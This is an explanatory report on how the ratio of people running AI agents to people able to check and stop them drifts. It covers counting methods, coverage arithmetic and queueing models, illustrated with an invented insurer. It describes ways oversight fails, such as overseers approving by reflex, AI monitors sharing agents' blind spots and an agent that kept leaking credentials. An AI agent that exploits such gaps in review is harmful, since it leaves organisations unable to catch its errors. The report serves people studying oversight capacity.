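# Ratios of AI deployers to AI overseers and what happens when they drift

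## What the ratio measures and why it moves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on files, accounts or other systems as it does so. Organisations that use agents need people who can check what the agents do and stop them when something goes wrong. The oversight ratio compares the number of people who set agents to work with the number who can check them. Drift is a change in this ratio that nobody decided on, and it happens mostly because organisations gain new agents faster than they gain people competent to check them.

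In an ordinary case, someone in a personnel department might spend an afternoon in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building agents, making one that searches the department's shared site, answers colleagues' questions and opens a help-desk ticket when it finds no answer. The agent works the same day, but a colleague in IT then has to find out whose permissions it uses, what data it can reach, who will own it next year and what its log records. Those questions come from *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* (2026), an article by Braintree, an IT vendor in Johannesburg. The article also gives an example of what the checker may find. Such an agent shows each person only what that person may open, but if somebody once gave the whole company access to a site holding salary data, the agent will tell anyone who asks what anyone earns. The agent is working as designed, so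 the checker has to look for the fault in an old sharing setting.

The number of agents can grow quickly. *The hurdle was git, not the AI* (Vonk, 2026) retells a customer story from the AI developer Anthropic about ABC Legal, a US company with 1,100 employees that delivers legal documents. Fifteen people from its steering committee, none of them software developers, each had a working agent within a week. They trained their teams, and within a month the company was running more than fifty agents.

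### Terms

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent, much as above, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. In this report, a *deployer* is a person who sets an agent to work, whether or not they built it. EU law uses the same word for the organisation or person using an AI system, so a company whose 300 employees run agents can be one deployer under EU law but 300 in this report.

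An *overseer* is a person with the skill, access, time and authority to check agents and stop them. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in companies, summarises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring people who can interpret, intervene and override. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that a rule requiring human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers are unable to do the checking, so naming an approver is not enough. Deployers watch their own agents, and some do it well, but a personnel officer who did not think about the sharing settings before building an agent will probably not think of them afterwards.

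*Review* means checking a single action or output. *Audit* means checking an agent, or a set of agents, as a whole: its permissions, its records and a sample of its actions. The salary case shows why an organisation needs both. The agent's answer gave the correct salary, so a reviewer would pass it, but an auditor who looked at the permissions would find the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and adds that full testing of multi-step behaviour costs more than most organisations can afford.

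### Three measures that people confuse

"The ratio" can mean deployers per overseer, agents per overseer, or consequential actions per hour that overseers have available for review. A consequential action is one that could cause loss or harm and therefore calls for review.

An example department has 20 deployers, 40 agents and 2 overseers. Each agent takes 10 consequential actions a week and each overseer has 10 hours a week for review, so the overseers have 20 hours to review 400 actions. The table shows what happens when one or two things change at a time.

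| What changes | Deployers per overseer | Agents per overseer | Consequential actions per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Each deployer runs six agents instead of two | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| The same agents get wider permissions and take 30 consequential actions a week each | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Other duties halve the overseers' review time | 10 | 20 | 40 |
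| Deployers and agents double, but tighter permissions halve each agent's consequential actions | 20 | 40 | 20 |

An overseer who reviews every action has three minutes for each at 20 actions an hour, and one minute at 60. A manager who tracked only headcount would miss the change in the second, third and fourth rows, and would see a doubling in the last row even though the review work hadn't changed.

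The cruder counts are still useful. Audit work grows with the number of agents, so the 80 agents in the last row need twice as many audits as the original 40. The number of deployers gives some idea of how fast everything else could change next month. A weakness of the third measure is that it treats every action as equally hard to check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues that finds the problem of scale is worst when a task is easy to perform and hard to verify.

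Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) proposed a better-known but different measure, the "human-agent ratio", which is the balance between agents and the people who guide them, and warned that too many agents per person would overwhelm human judgement. The people in that ratio are largely deployers. The same report expects every employee to become an "agent boss", so a firm where 200 employees run five agents each would have a ratio of 1 to 5 even if nobody else checked the agents' work.

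No single ratio suits all work. Creative Strategies' *Microsoft’s latest Work Trend Index and the Birth of the Frontier Firm* suggests that 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 might be suitable for personnel work and 1 to 300 for repetitive supply-chain work, but these are illustrative guesses that aren't based on measurement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the idea of "span of control", the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. Research on human organisations has found that this number depends on the goal and the field. The paper's equivalent for agents is the number that one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. More sensitive tasks may justify paying for closer oversight.

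### Why the ratio drifts

A deployer can add an agent in an afternoon, but to add an overseer, a company has to find a budget, hire or train someone, and give that person access and authority. No single agent looks big enough to justify a new post, so the decision to hire never quite comes up. Sometimes nobody can see how many agents are running. Vonk reports that nobody at ABC Legal had an overview of employees' automations when they ran as scheduled tasks on individual machines, before the company moved them to a shared platform.

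*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that agents often reduce the effort of assembling a piece of work more than the effort of defending it, especially where judging quality needs expertise and context. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) offers a reason, drawn from scientific papers. Fluent text looks plausible, so a checker has to reconstruct the argument to find out whether it is reliable. Every checker has to repeat that reconstruction, while the author structures the argument only once.

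Two people at daily.dev, a news site for programmers, built a 29,000-line internal agent, using a coding agent to write most of the code. They found that security was the hard part, because their agent kept leaking credentials in new ways.

Companies have a motive to let the gap grow, too. They buy agents because agents work on their own, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can cost enough to undermine that benefit. The strain on overseers may stay hidden at first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes overseers who face more requests than they can examine and start approving them by reflex, long before any visible failure.

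### A model of cheap work and costly checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this imbalance into a formal model of the whole economy. They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1) and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = *i* ÷ *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

*K* is computing power multiplied by the knowledge AI systems can draw on, *w* is the wage, *t* is the time until a task's result shows whether the work was right, and *S* is the stock of human experience. Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than *w*. They can afford to verify the work when verifying it costs less than *B*, the most they will pay for it.

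If the wage is 1 and *K* is 0.4, agents are the cheaper choice for 40% of tasks. Doubling *K* raises that to 80%. But *K* does not appear in the second formula, so the share of tasks that firms can afford to verify stays the same. If that share is half, at least 30% of all tasks are now ones where agents are cheaper but checking their work costs too much. Catalini and colleagues call this region the "Runaway Risk Zone".

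The waiting time *t* ranges from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for a venture-capital investment. A longer wait raises the cost of verification even when the examination is short, because whoever signs off remains answerable until the outcome is known. Verification therefore includes more than the hours of review in the table above, and the model does not convert directly into a number of staff.

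In the model, people gain experience through routine work and deliberate practice. Its long-run level equals the time they spend on both, divided by the rate at which skill fades. If agents take over half of the routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. The paper's term for this is the "Missing Junior Loop", and its supporting evidence is a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment fell by 16% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The finding fits the mechanism, but it measures employment rather than people's ability to verify work.

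Pay is the other channel. If an expert with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues argue that this can happen in frontier fields where feedback is slow, so the best checkers go to the firms that would lose the most from a failure.

Firms keep deploying agents they don't check because, in the model, each firm weighs the cost of checking only against the part of the harm it will bear itself. In an invented example, an agent saves a firm $50 on each task, and a check that would catch any error costs $40. One task in a hundred goes wrong, at a cost of $1,000 to the firm and $9,000 to other people. The firm keeps $10 per task if it checks and an expected $40 if it doesn't, because its own expected loss from errors is only $10. So it skips the check, although the expected loss to everyone together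 is $100 per task. If the firm had to bear the whole loss, it would pay for the check. The model's main remedies, such as strict liability and compulsory insurance, move that loss back to the firm.

Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. In the core version, computing power grows along a path set outside the model, while the wage and the verification budget stay constant. The paper acknowledges that both could change, because scarce checkers would earn more and liability would raise what firms will pay. It also assumes that people do less routine work as agents do more. Most important, it assumes that the cost of verification does not depend on computing power. When the model lets firms use AI to check AI, that cost does fall, but the danger returns because the checking system is assumed to share the agent's blind spots. The paper sets the penalty for this far above 1 without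 estimating it. The curves in the core model are illustrations and are not based on data from actual firms. The model gives a coherent account of how unchecked work could pile up, but other evidence is needed to tell whether it does so in a given company, and how fast.

### The case against counting people

The opposite view is that a rising number of deployers per overseer may be harmless if better agents, safer defaults or automated auditors reduce what people have to check. This view draws on the last row of the table, where the headcount ratio worsened but the review work did not.

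Anthropic argues that oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. It cites data from its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that experienced users keep watching and step in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users missed. The users were also mostly doing software work, which they can test by running it. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

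Safe defaults shift effort from each agent to the platform it runs on. Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, says anyone can prototype a useful AI assistant in an afternoon. It built a platform that supplies the security and data connections so that analysts and product managers don't have to. According to Braintree, Microsoft's guidance lets personal agents stay private with few formal requirements and reserves the full set of controls for critical agents. *The VibeSec Reckoning* describes a "harness" of controls around coding agents. Some controls steer the agent before it acts, and others, such as test suites, check the code afterwards. A test suite doesn't require an extra overseer when the number of agents doubles.

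*The CASE Framework* states the argument as an inequality in which human capacity multiplied by the gain from tools must at least match the variety of what the agents do. It is hard to see how a company would measure "variety", but the multiplication is useful because it means two overseers with good tools may do the work of ten without them. Catalini and colleagues accept a version of this in their model, where tools that make agents' behaviour easier to see lower the cost of verification, and some results, such as mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to produce. *Redrawing the AI Map* likewise predicts that the imbalance will shrink wherever checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools. *Law at the Speed of AI* is more sceptical of AI monitors, because they face the same risks as the agents they watch and can identify a problem without preventing it.

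The disagreement is about how much an overseer can achieve in an hour, and whether that rises as fast as the number of consequential actions the agents take. In the third row of the table, those actions tripled. The department is no worse off if new tools let the two overseers check three times as many actions an hour and still catch the same share of errors, but it is worse off if the tools only help them click "approve" three times as fast. Counting overseers can't distinguish these cases, so *READY or Not* treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

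## Counting deployers, agents and overseers

To calculate an oversight ratio, an organisation has to count its deployers, agents and overseers, but no ordinary business record contains these numbers. Agents leave traces in several systems that exist for other purposes. A staff directory lists job titles, but a person with the right title may have no way of stopping an agent.

### Making the inventory

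The organisation first needs a rule for what counts as one agent. A workable rule is to count each standing setup, meaning a set of instructions with its own permissions and an owner. An agent that runs a hundred times in a month still counts as one, but if three departments each copy it and connect it to their own files, they have three agents. Idle agents stay in the count until someone removes their permissions, because they could start again at any time.

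The next step is to collect lists from every system where an agent might leave a trace.

| Record | Agents it shows | Agents it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Build platforms, such as Copilot Studio | Agents made on that platform, usually with an owner | Agents made on other platforms, and scripts on someone's laptop |
| Identity systems, which hold accounts and permissions | Agents with accounts of their own, and what each can reach | Agents that run under an employee's own login |
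| Network and device records | Programs that contact AI services | Agents on personal devices, and agents whose traffic looks like ordinary chatbot use |
| Spending records, such as invoices and expense claims | AI services that the organisation pays for | Free tools, agents included in an existing licence, and individual agents that share one bill |

Build platforms are the easiest place to start counting agents, but one platform's list is rarely enough. In survey data from the news site VentureBeat, the median enterprise ran three agent platforms at once (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). Microsoft (2026) says this happens when a sales team builds in Salesforce, a data team in Databricks and the developers in Amazon Bedrock, and that each platform may have its own console and list of agents.

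Microsoft's Agent 365 product copies such lists into one registry. It also gives each connected agent an identity in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, so that administrators can tell agents from people and cut off an agent's access. The registry shows where each connected agent was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. Only some platforms also pass on what the agent was asked and what it did, so some agents in the registry can be much harder to audit than others.

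Agents that run under an employee's own login are harder to find because the identity system shows only the employee. A build platform's list wouldn't include scheduled tasks on individual machines, such as those at ABC Legal. Device records offer the best chance of finding these, and in November 2026 Microsoft added tools for discovering agents on employees' machines.

Someone then has to merge the lists, because the same agent may appear as an entry on a platform, an account in the identity system and a line on a bill. Counting it three times would make the inventory unreliable. Microsoft's February 2026 security report, *Cyber Pulse*, recommends knowing who owns each agent, what systems and data it touches and how it behaves. It also makes sense to record when the agent last ran and the name of a person who can stop it.

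Some companies already have a list of AI projects, which they could use instead for any work large enough to be a project. Boston Consulting Group, for example, has a tool that catalogues all its internal and client projects and starts assessing their risks before work begins. But an agent that someone makes in an afternoon may never become a project, so the list could miss it.

The inventory also gives a first count of deployers. The owner field alone would undercount them, because several people may run an agent that one of them built. Run logs show who started each agent. If an agent runs on a schedule, the deployer is whoever set the schedule. Each person counts once, however many agents they run. Some agents will belong to people who have left, and the organisation should give these agents a new owner or switch them off.

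### Estimating the agents nobody registered

Even a careful inventory will be incomplete, but the overlap between two lists gives some idea of how much is missing. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch carries a mark. For agents, the formula is:

estimated total = agents on list A × agents on list B ÷ agents on both

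Larkfield, an invented insurance company, wants to know how many agents it has in January. Its build platforms and identity system together show 360 agents (list A). Its network, device and spending records show 250 (list B). List A includes 180 of the agents on list B, or 72%. If it also includes 72% of all agents, the total is 360 ÷ 0.72, or 500. The two lists name 430 different agents, so about 70 are probably on neither. Larkfield uses 500 as its January figure.

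The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change an agent's chance of being on the other. That is often wrong. A busy agent that the IT department set up tends to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. An agent that comes with an existing licence may be on the platform's list but never produce a bill, which has the opposite effect. Matching errors also distort the estimate. If Larkfield's staff had missed 30 of the 180 matches, they would have estimated 600 agents instead of 500. The method also can't count agents that had no chance of being on either list, such as one that an employee runs at home on a personal account.

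Searching a random sample of laptops gives a useful second estimate. If a company with 2,000 laptops searches 100 of them thoroughly and finds unregistered agents on eight, its best estimate is that 160 laptops have such agents, although with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be from 70 to 300. The company can also ask people. They are more likely to answer honestly if they can register an agent without penalty, so it is better to ask before blocking unapproved tools.

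### Published figures on agents and deployers

According to *Cyber Pulse*, more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools, which require little or no programming. The figure comes from Microsoft's own usage records for two of its tools, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, in the last 28 days of November 2025. An agent counted as active if it was in production and, during those 28 days, at least one user had engaged with it or it had run on its own at least once. A company where one person used one agent once counts the same as a company with ten thousand busy agents. The figure also leaves out agents built with other vendors' tools. It is good evidence that agents have reached most large American companies, but it doesn't show how many agents or deployers a typical one has.

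The report also states that 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned agents for work. This figure comes from an online survey of 1,725 data security leaders in July and August 2025, according to Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, a blog post that accompanied the report. Microsoft's press release, however, describes it as something employees themselves report. Security leaders know about the unsanctioned agents they have caught and have to guess at the rest. Microsoft doesn't give the wording of the question, so it is hard to tell how they arrived at an answer. Multiplying a company's headcount by 29% therefore wouldn't give a reliable number of deployers.

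More recent surveys give higher numbers, but they measure other things. Hale (2026), in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, reports that two-thirds of workers use AI tools their employer hasn't approved. That figure includes people who paste text into a chatbot, which is not an agent in the sense used here. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, covers a report by the security vendor Reco, whose headline figure is a share of tools, not people. The three numbers are therefore not evidence that unapproved agents have more than doubled in a year.

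Microsoft's count of agents is the newest. By 17 November 2026, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May. When a company connects an existing platform, all the agents already on it enter the registry at once, so some of the 50 million may be years old, and some may no longer run. A sudden jump in an organisation's own registry may likewise mean that it found old agents rather than that people built new ones.

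Microsoft's figures for its own staff suggest that many registered agents do very little. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reported more than 500,000 agents visible across the company, which together gave employees more than 65,000 responses a day. Even if every response came from a different agent, only about 13% of the agents answered an employee on an average day. Some of the others may have been running in the background. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how many actions need review, although even an idle agent needs an audit if it has access to payroll.

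### Techaisle's 144 agents per employee

Some published ratios are far higher than an inventory of this kind would produce. Techaisle's *144 AI Agents Per Human Employee*, an article by a market research firm that studies small and medium-sized businesses, gives ratios of 144 agents per employee for midmarket companies and 59 for small ones. By comparison, ABC Legal has about fifty agents for 1,100 employees, or roughly one for every 22 people.

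Part of the difference comes from the sample, because Techaisle looked only at companies that had moved beyond ready-made AI features and built their own systems of agents. It warns that the ratios don't describe small businesses in general, most of which are still struggling to get past pilot projects. The article doesn't give the sample size.

The larger part comes from what Techaisle counts as an agent. In its example, signing up a new business customer triggers five small agents, which separately verify the company, provide the licences, look up the risk of losing the customer, assemble welcome materials and update the accounts. Each disappears when its task is done, and Techaisle counts all of them over "a typical operating period". If a company signs up 20 customers in that period, this method gives 100 agents, while an inventory of standing setups gives five.

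The article doesn't define the operating period, and the ratio means little without it. A ratio of 144 agents per employee means that the company starts about seven agents per employee per working day if the period is a month with 20 working days, or fewer than one if it is a year with 240. Both rates are believable for a heavily automated business, and neither means that each employee has 144 agents to look after.

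Techaisle's measure is relevant because each short-lived agent may take an action that someone ought to check, but it belongs in a count of actions. Dividing 144 by the number of overseers would mix up how often agents run with how many sets of permissions there are to audit.

### Who counts as an overseer

An overseer needs skill, access, time and authority, and an organisation can test for each. To test skill, it can give the person a set of past actions, some with known faults, and count how many faults they find. To test access, it can check that the person can open an agent's log and list of permissions without help. To test time, it can check that they have hours reserved for oversight. To test authority, it can ask them to suspend a harmless test agent without anyone's approval.

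Many people with oversight in their job description would fail at least one test. Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024) found in *Privacy Governance Report 2024* that over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on responsibilities beyond their existing job, so someone may be given an oversight role without any time to do it. Others may have the authority to intervene but no technical means of doing so. In the survey that Plumb reports, 21% of enterprises could not stop an agent's runaway spending in real time.

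Larkfield's policies list 25 people who approve agents or belong to its AI governance team. Three of them can't reliably spot a faulty action, four can't open the logs, five have no protected hours, and three would have to ask a manager before stopping anything. That leaves 10 overseers for 200 deployers. If Larkfield had counted all 25, it would have reported 8 deployers per overseer instead of 20.

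An overseer who also runs agents belongs in both counts, but someone else has to check those agents. It also helps to record each overseer's protected hours next to their name.

### What surveys show about oversight staff

No survey counts overseers in this strict sense. The nearest figures are for AI governance teams. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, provides a detailed set from a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. It concludes that most of these teams are small and that there was no sign they would grow much in 2025.

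The IAPP asked how many people each organisation would need for AI governance over the next 12 months. About 78% of respondents said between one and ten, 13% said between 11 and 20, and the average was 9.8. The respondents' organisations had 24,565 employees on average, or roughly one AI governance person for every 2,500 employees. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a few very large employers raise both averages. The 9.8 is also the number of people organisations expected to need, not the number already in post. The report is inconsistent about whether the answers refer to all the people to be assigned to the work or only to additional staff.

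Few organisations were hiring to meet this need. Only ten of 671 respondents expected to need nobody, but just 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. Some planned to give the work to existing staff. Most respondents (64%) called their AI governance budget insufficient, while 18% called it sufficient.

Counting the members of an AI governance team can give the wrong number of overseers. At Mastercard, one of the report's case studies, the core team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. They screen proposed uses of AI for risk and pass potentially high-risk ones to a council of senior leaders, but some of them may never open an agent's log. The count can also miss overseers elsewhere in a company. TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, trains "data stewards" within its business units to help colleagues with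 AI impact assessments, and some of these stewards might pass all four tests.

The IAPP ran its survey in spring 2024, before agents were common in offices, so a later figure would be more useful. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) drew on a survey of more than 600 IAPP members between April and June 2025, but the IAPP planned to publish team sizes separately. No series appears to measure the size of AI governance teams the same way each year.

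The closest thing to a trend comes from privacy teams, which often take on AI governance and appear to be shrinking. In the IAPP's survey, privacy had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, level with legal and compliance. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year (ISACA, 2026). Some of the fall could come from a change in who answered the survey, and a smaller privacy team doesn't necessarily mean fewer people checking agents. Still, 47% of respondents said technical privacy roles were understaffed, and 53% saw skills gaps in the profession.

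Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. More than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. The survey measures opinion, and a company might close such a gap with better software instead of more staff.

There seems to be no public count of people who hold certificates in AI auditing specifically, so certificates can't be used to track how the number of competent people is changing. The IAPP offers a certificate called AI Governance Professional, and a manager at the IT company HCLTech says in its report that the certificate helps candidates stand out. A count of certificate holders would be an imperfect measure anyway, because a certificate is evidence of skill, but its holder may have no access to an employer's agents and no time to check them.

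### Staff at public bodies

Public bodies are also short of staff. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced AI models so that it could enforce the EU's AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise that to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short article on a Czech website. AI Founders expects that with 36 people, enforcement will mostly be in response to complaints. In October, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) noted continuing criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

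The 36 and the 160 don't form a trend, because one is a headcount and the other is a request. There also seems to be no consistent public series of yearly headcounts for the EU AI Office or for the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. These officials don't belong in a company's count of its own overseers anyway. They examine AI developers and their models, so they would not notice, for example, that an insurer's agent has access to the wrong folder.

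### Larkfield a year later

Larkfield repeats its inventory the following January, using the same definition of an agent and the same method of estimating unregistered ones, and applies the same four tests to its overseers. Because the method hasn't changed, differences between the two counts should mostly reflect changes in the company.

| | January | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | 200 | 600 | 3 times as many |
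| Agents, including an estimate for unregistered ones | 500 | 2,000 | 4 times as many |
| Overseers | 10 | 13 | 30% more |
| Deployers per overseer | 20 | 46 | 2.3 times as high |
| Agents per overseer | 50 | 154 | 3.1 times as high |

The number of agents per overseer at Larkfield tripled without anyone deciding that it should, even though the company hired three more overseers. A report that mentioned only the hiring would make this look like an improvement. By the second January, Larkfield would have needed 30 overseers to keep 20 deployers per overseer, and 40 to keep 50 agents per overseer. The second figure is higher because the average deployer now runs 3.3 agents instead of 2.5.

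## Working out how much the overseers can check

In January, each of Larkfield's 10 overseers has 20 protected hours a week, so the company's review capacity is 200 hours a week. Its agents take 10,000 consequential actions a week, and an overseer needs an average of 6 minutes to check one properly. Checking all of them would take 1,000 hours, so the overseers can check at most 20% of them.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studies institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can review, and puts the comparison in a general form. Proper review of everything is possible only if:

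volume × time per item ≤ capacity

Coverage is capacity divided by the left-hand side, capped at 100%. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) uses the same ratio for the share of scientific claims that a journal or conference can verify.

A year later, Larkfield's agents take four times as many actions, and each overseer still has 20 hours.

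| | January | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions a week | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Hours needed, at 6 minutes each | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours available | 200 | 260 |
| Coverage | 20% | 6.5% |
| Overseers needed to check everything | 50 | 200 |

Suppose that 1% of the actions are faulty and that a check always finds the fault. In January, the overseers find 20 of the 100 faulty actions each week. A year later, they find 26 of 400. Larkfield would record slightly more faults than before, although the number of undetected faulty actions rose from 80 a week to 374. Better agents might not solve this. Even if the fault rate halved, the number of faulty actions would double, because the agents take four times as many actions.

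Low coverage may also make people work less carefully. In a model by You and colleagues, authors divide their effort between making their work correct and making it look correct. As reviewers verify a smaller share of claims, authors gain more from making their work look correct, and below a certain share they put no effort into making it correct. The model is deliberately simple and concerns scientists, but a deployer who knows that overseers check 6.5% of actions has a similar reason to skip testing an agent.

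### What goes into the six minutes

The time per item should include everything the overseer has to do. Naito divides it into triage (working out what kind of output this is and what standard applies), judgement, and response. At an insurer, an overseer might see that an agent has refused a claim, compare the refusal with the policy, reverse it, and contact the customer. If Larkfield timed only the judgement step, it would overestimate its coverage.

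Cutting the time spent on each check raises the coverage figure, but it can make the checks worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

The number of items that need review also depends on the agents, in ways their accuracy alone doesn't predict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. If those shares applied to Larkfield's 10,000 actions, the second system would need 96 fewer hours of review a week, nearly five overseers' time.

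### When full review stops being possible

Larkfield can't check everything, but it could decide to check every high-risk action, such as a large payment or the refusal of a claim. These are a tenth of the total, so they need 100 hours a week in January and the overseers have 200. That looks comfortable, but the load is growing fourfold a year, while capacity grows by 30% of its January level. After *t* years:

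hours needed = 100 × 4^*t*

hours available = 200 × (1 + 0.3*t*)

The hours the overseers need equal the hours they have when 4^*t* = 2 × (1 + 0.3*t*), at *t* ≈ 0.62 years, or about 7.5 months. After seven months they need 224 hours a week and have 235. After eight months they need 252 and have 240.

Naito proves that this happens whenever the load compounds and capacity grows in a straight line. If *s* is the starting capacity divided by the starting load, *g* is the yearly growth of the load and *a* is the yearly growth of capacity, the time until the load exceeds capacity satisfies:

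*t* = [ln *s* + ln(1 + *at*)] ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

For Larkfield, *s* is 2, *g* is 3 (growth of 300%) and *a* is 0.3. Starting capacity and hiring appear only inside logarithms, so large increases in either add little time. Reducing the growth of the load adds more, because that growth is in the denominator.

| Starting capacity | Capacity growth per year | Load growth per year | Full review of high-risk actions lasts about |
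|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | None | Fourfold | 6 months |
| 200 hours | 30% | Fourfold | 7.5 months |
| 400 hours | 30% | Fourfold | 15 months |
| 200 hours | 30% | Twofold | 18.5 months |

Larkfield's hiring gains it only six weeks. Starting with ten more overseers would gain about seven months, and so would a tool that halved the time each check takes. If the load grew twofold instead of fourfold, Larkfield would gain 11 months without any extra overseers. Keeping pace with fourfold growth would take 160 overseers by the third January.

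Naito calls the capacity inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, meaning nobody has fitted it to records from a real institution. The argument is also about institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and courts. Naito excludes institutions that control their own volume, because their capacity may keep up. Larkfield can limit how many agents its staff run, so the table shows what happens if it doesn't. Fourfold growth also can't continue for many years, because the company would run out of work to give to agents, but this matters little here because the limit arrives in 7.5 months.

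### Delays before capacity runs out

Problems start before the overseers run out of hours. Actions arrive unevenly, and some take much longer to check than others, so a queue forms even when there is enough time on average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to teams that review AI output:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × variability factor × average time per check

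Here ρ is utilisation, the share of the available hours that the work takes up. The first factor is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. If an overseer has a separate queue and their checks take 6 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, an action waits an average of 24 minutes at 80% utilisation and almost two hours at 95%.

If Larkfield's overseers give priority to high-risk actions, those actions take up 50% of their time in January, 80% after about five months and 95% eight weeks later. A manager who looked only at total hours would still see spare hours. If the company wants to keep utilisation below 80% to avoid long delays, it has about five months to act instead of 7.5.

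The formula works only when the load is below 100% of capacity. Larkfield's full load is five times its capacity, so the queue would grow forever if every action had to wait for a check. In practice, most actions go ahead unchecked.

Uneven checking times make the queue worse. If 19 checks in 20 take 3 minutes and the other takes an hour, the average check takes about 6 minutes, but the average wait is more than five times what it would be if every check took 6 minutes. For the same reason, Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI can speed up a typical task and still slow down a team. In their example, a task takes an hour on average by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts come back later for repairs, which brings the average to 51 minutes. If six tasks arrive every ten hours, their formula gives an average wait of about 50 minutes without AI and an hour with it, because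 a few long repairs hold up everything behind them.

A busy reviewer also has good reason to check less. Time spent on one item delays all the others, so in the model a reviewer examines an item only if its chance of containing an error is above a threshold:

threshold = cost of an hour's delay to the queue ÷ (effectiveness of an hour's review × loss from a missed error)

A longer queue makes delay more harmful, which raises the threshold for checking a draft. In one of the paper's illustrations, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of containing an error would get checked before the rise and go through unread after it.

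Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not observe real reviewers. Their model also treats the reviewers as a single pool, whereas a real team may depend on one senior person. But it offers an explanation for hurried review other than laziness. A company can forbid overseers from skipping reviews of high-risk actions, but those actions will then wait longer and deployers will complain.

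### How many agents one person can look after

Robotics researchers have a measure called fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it together with neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the formula:

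fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

A robot that works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 10. If it needs 6 minutes, the fan-out is 5.5.

The same calculation works for Larkfield. An average agent takes 20 consequential actions a week, which need two hours of review. An overseer with 20 hours a week for review can therefore check all the consequential actions of 10 agents. Each overseer has 50 agents in January and 154 a year later, so coverage is again 20% and 6.5%.

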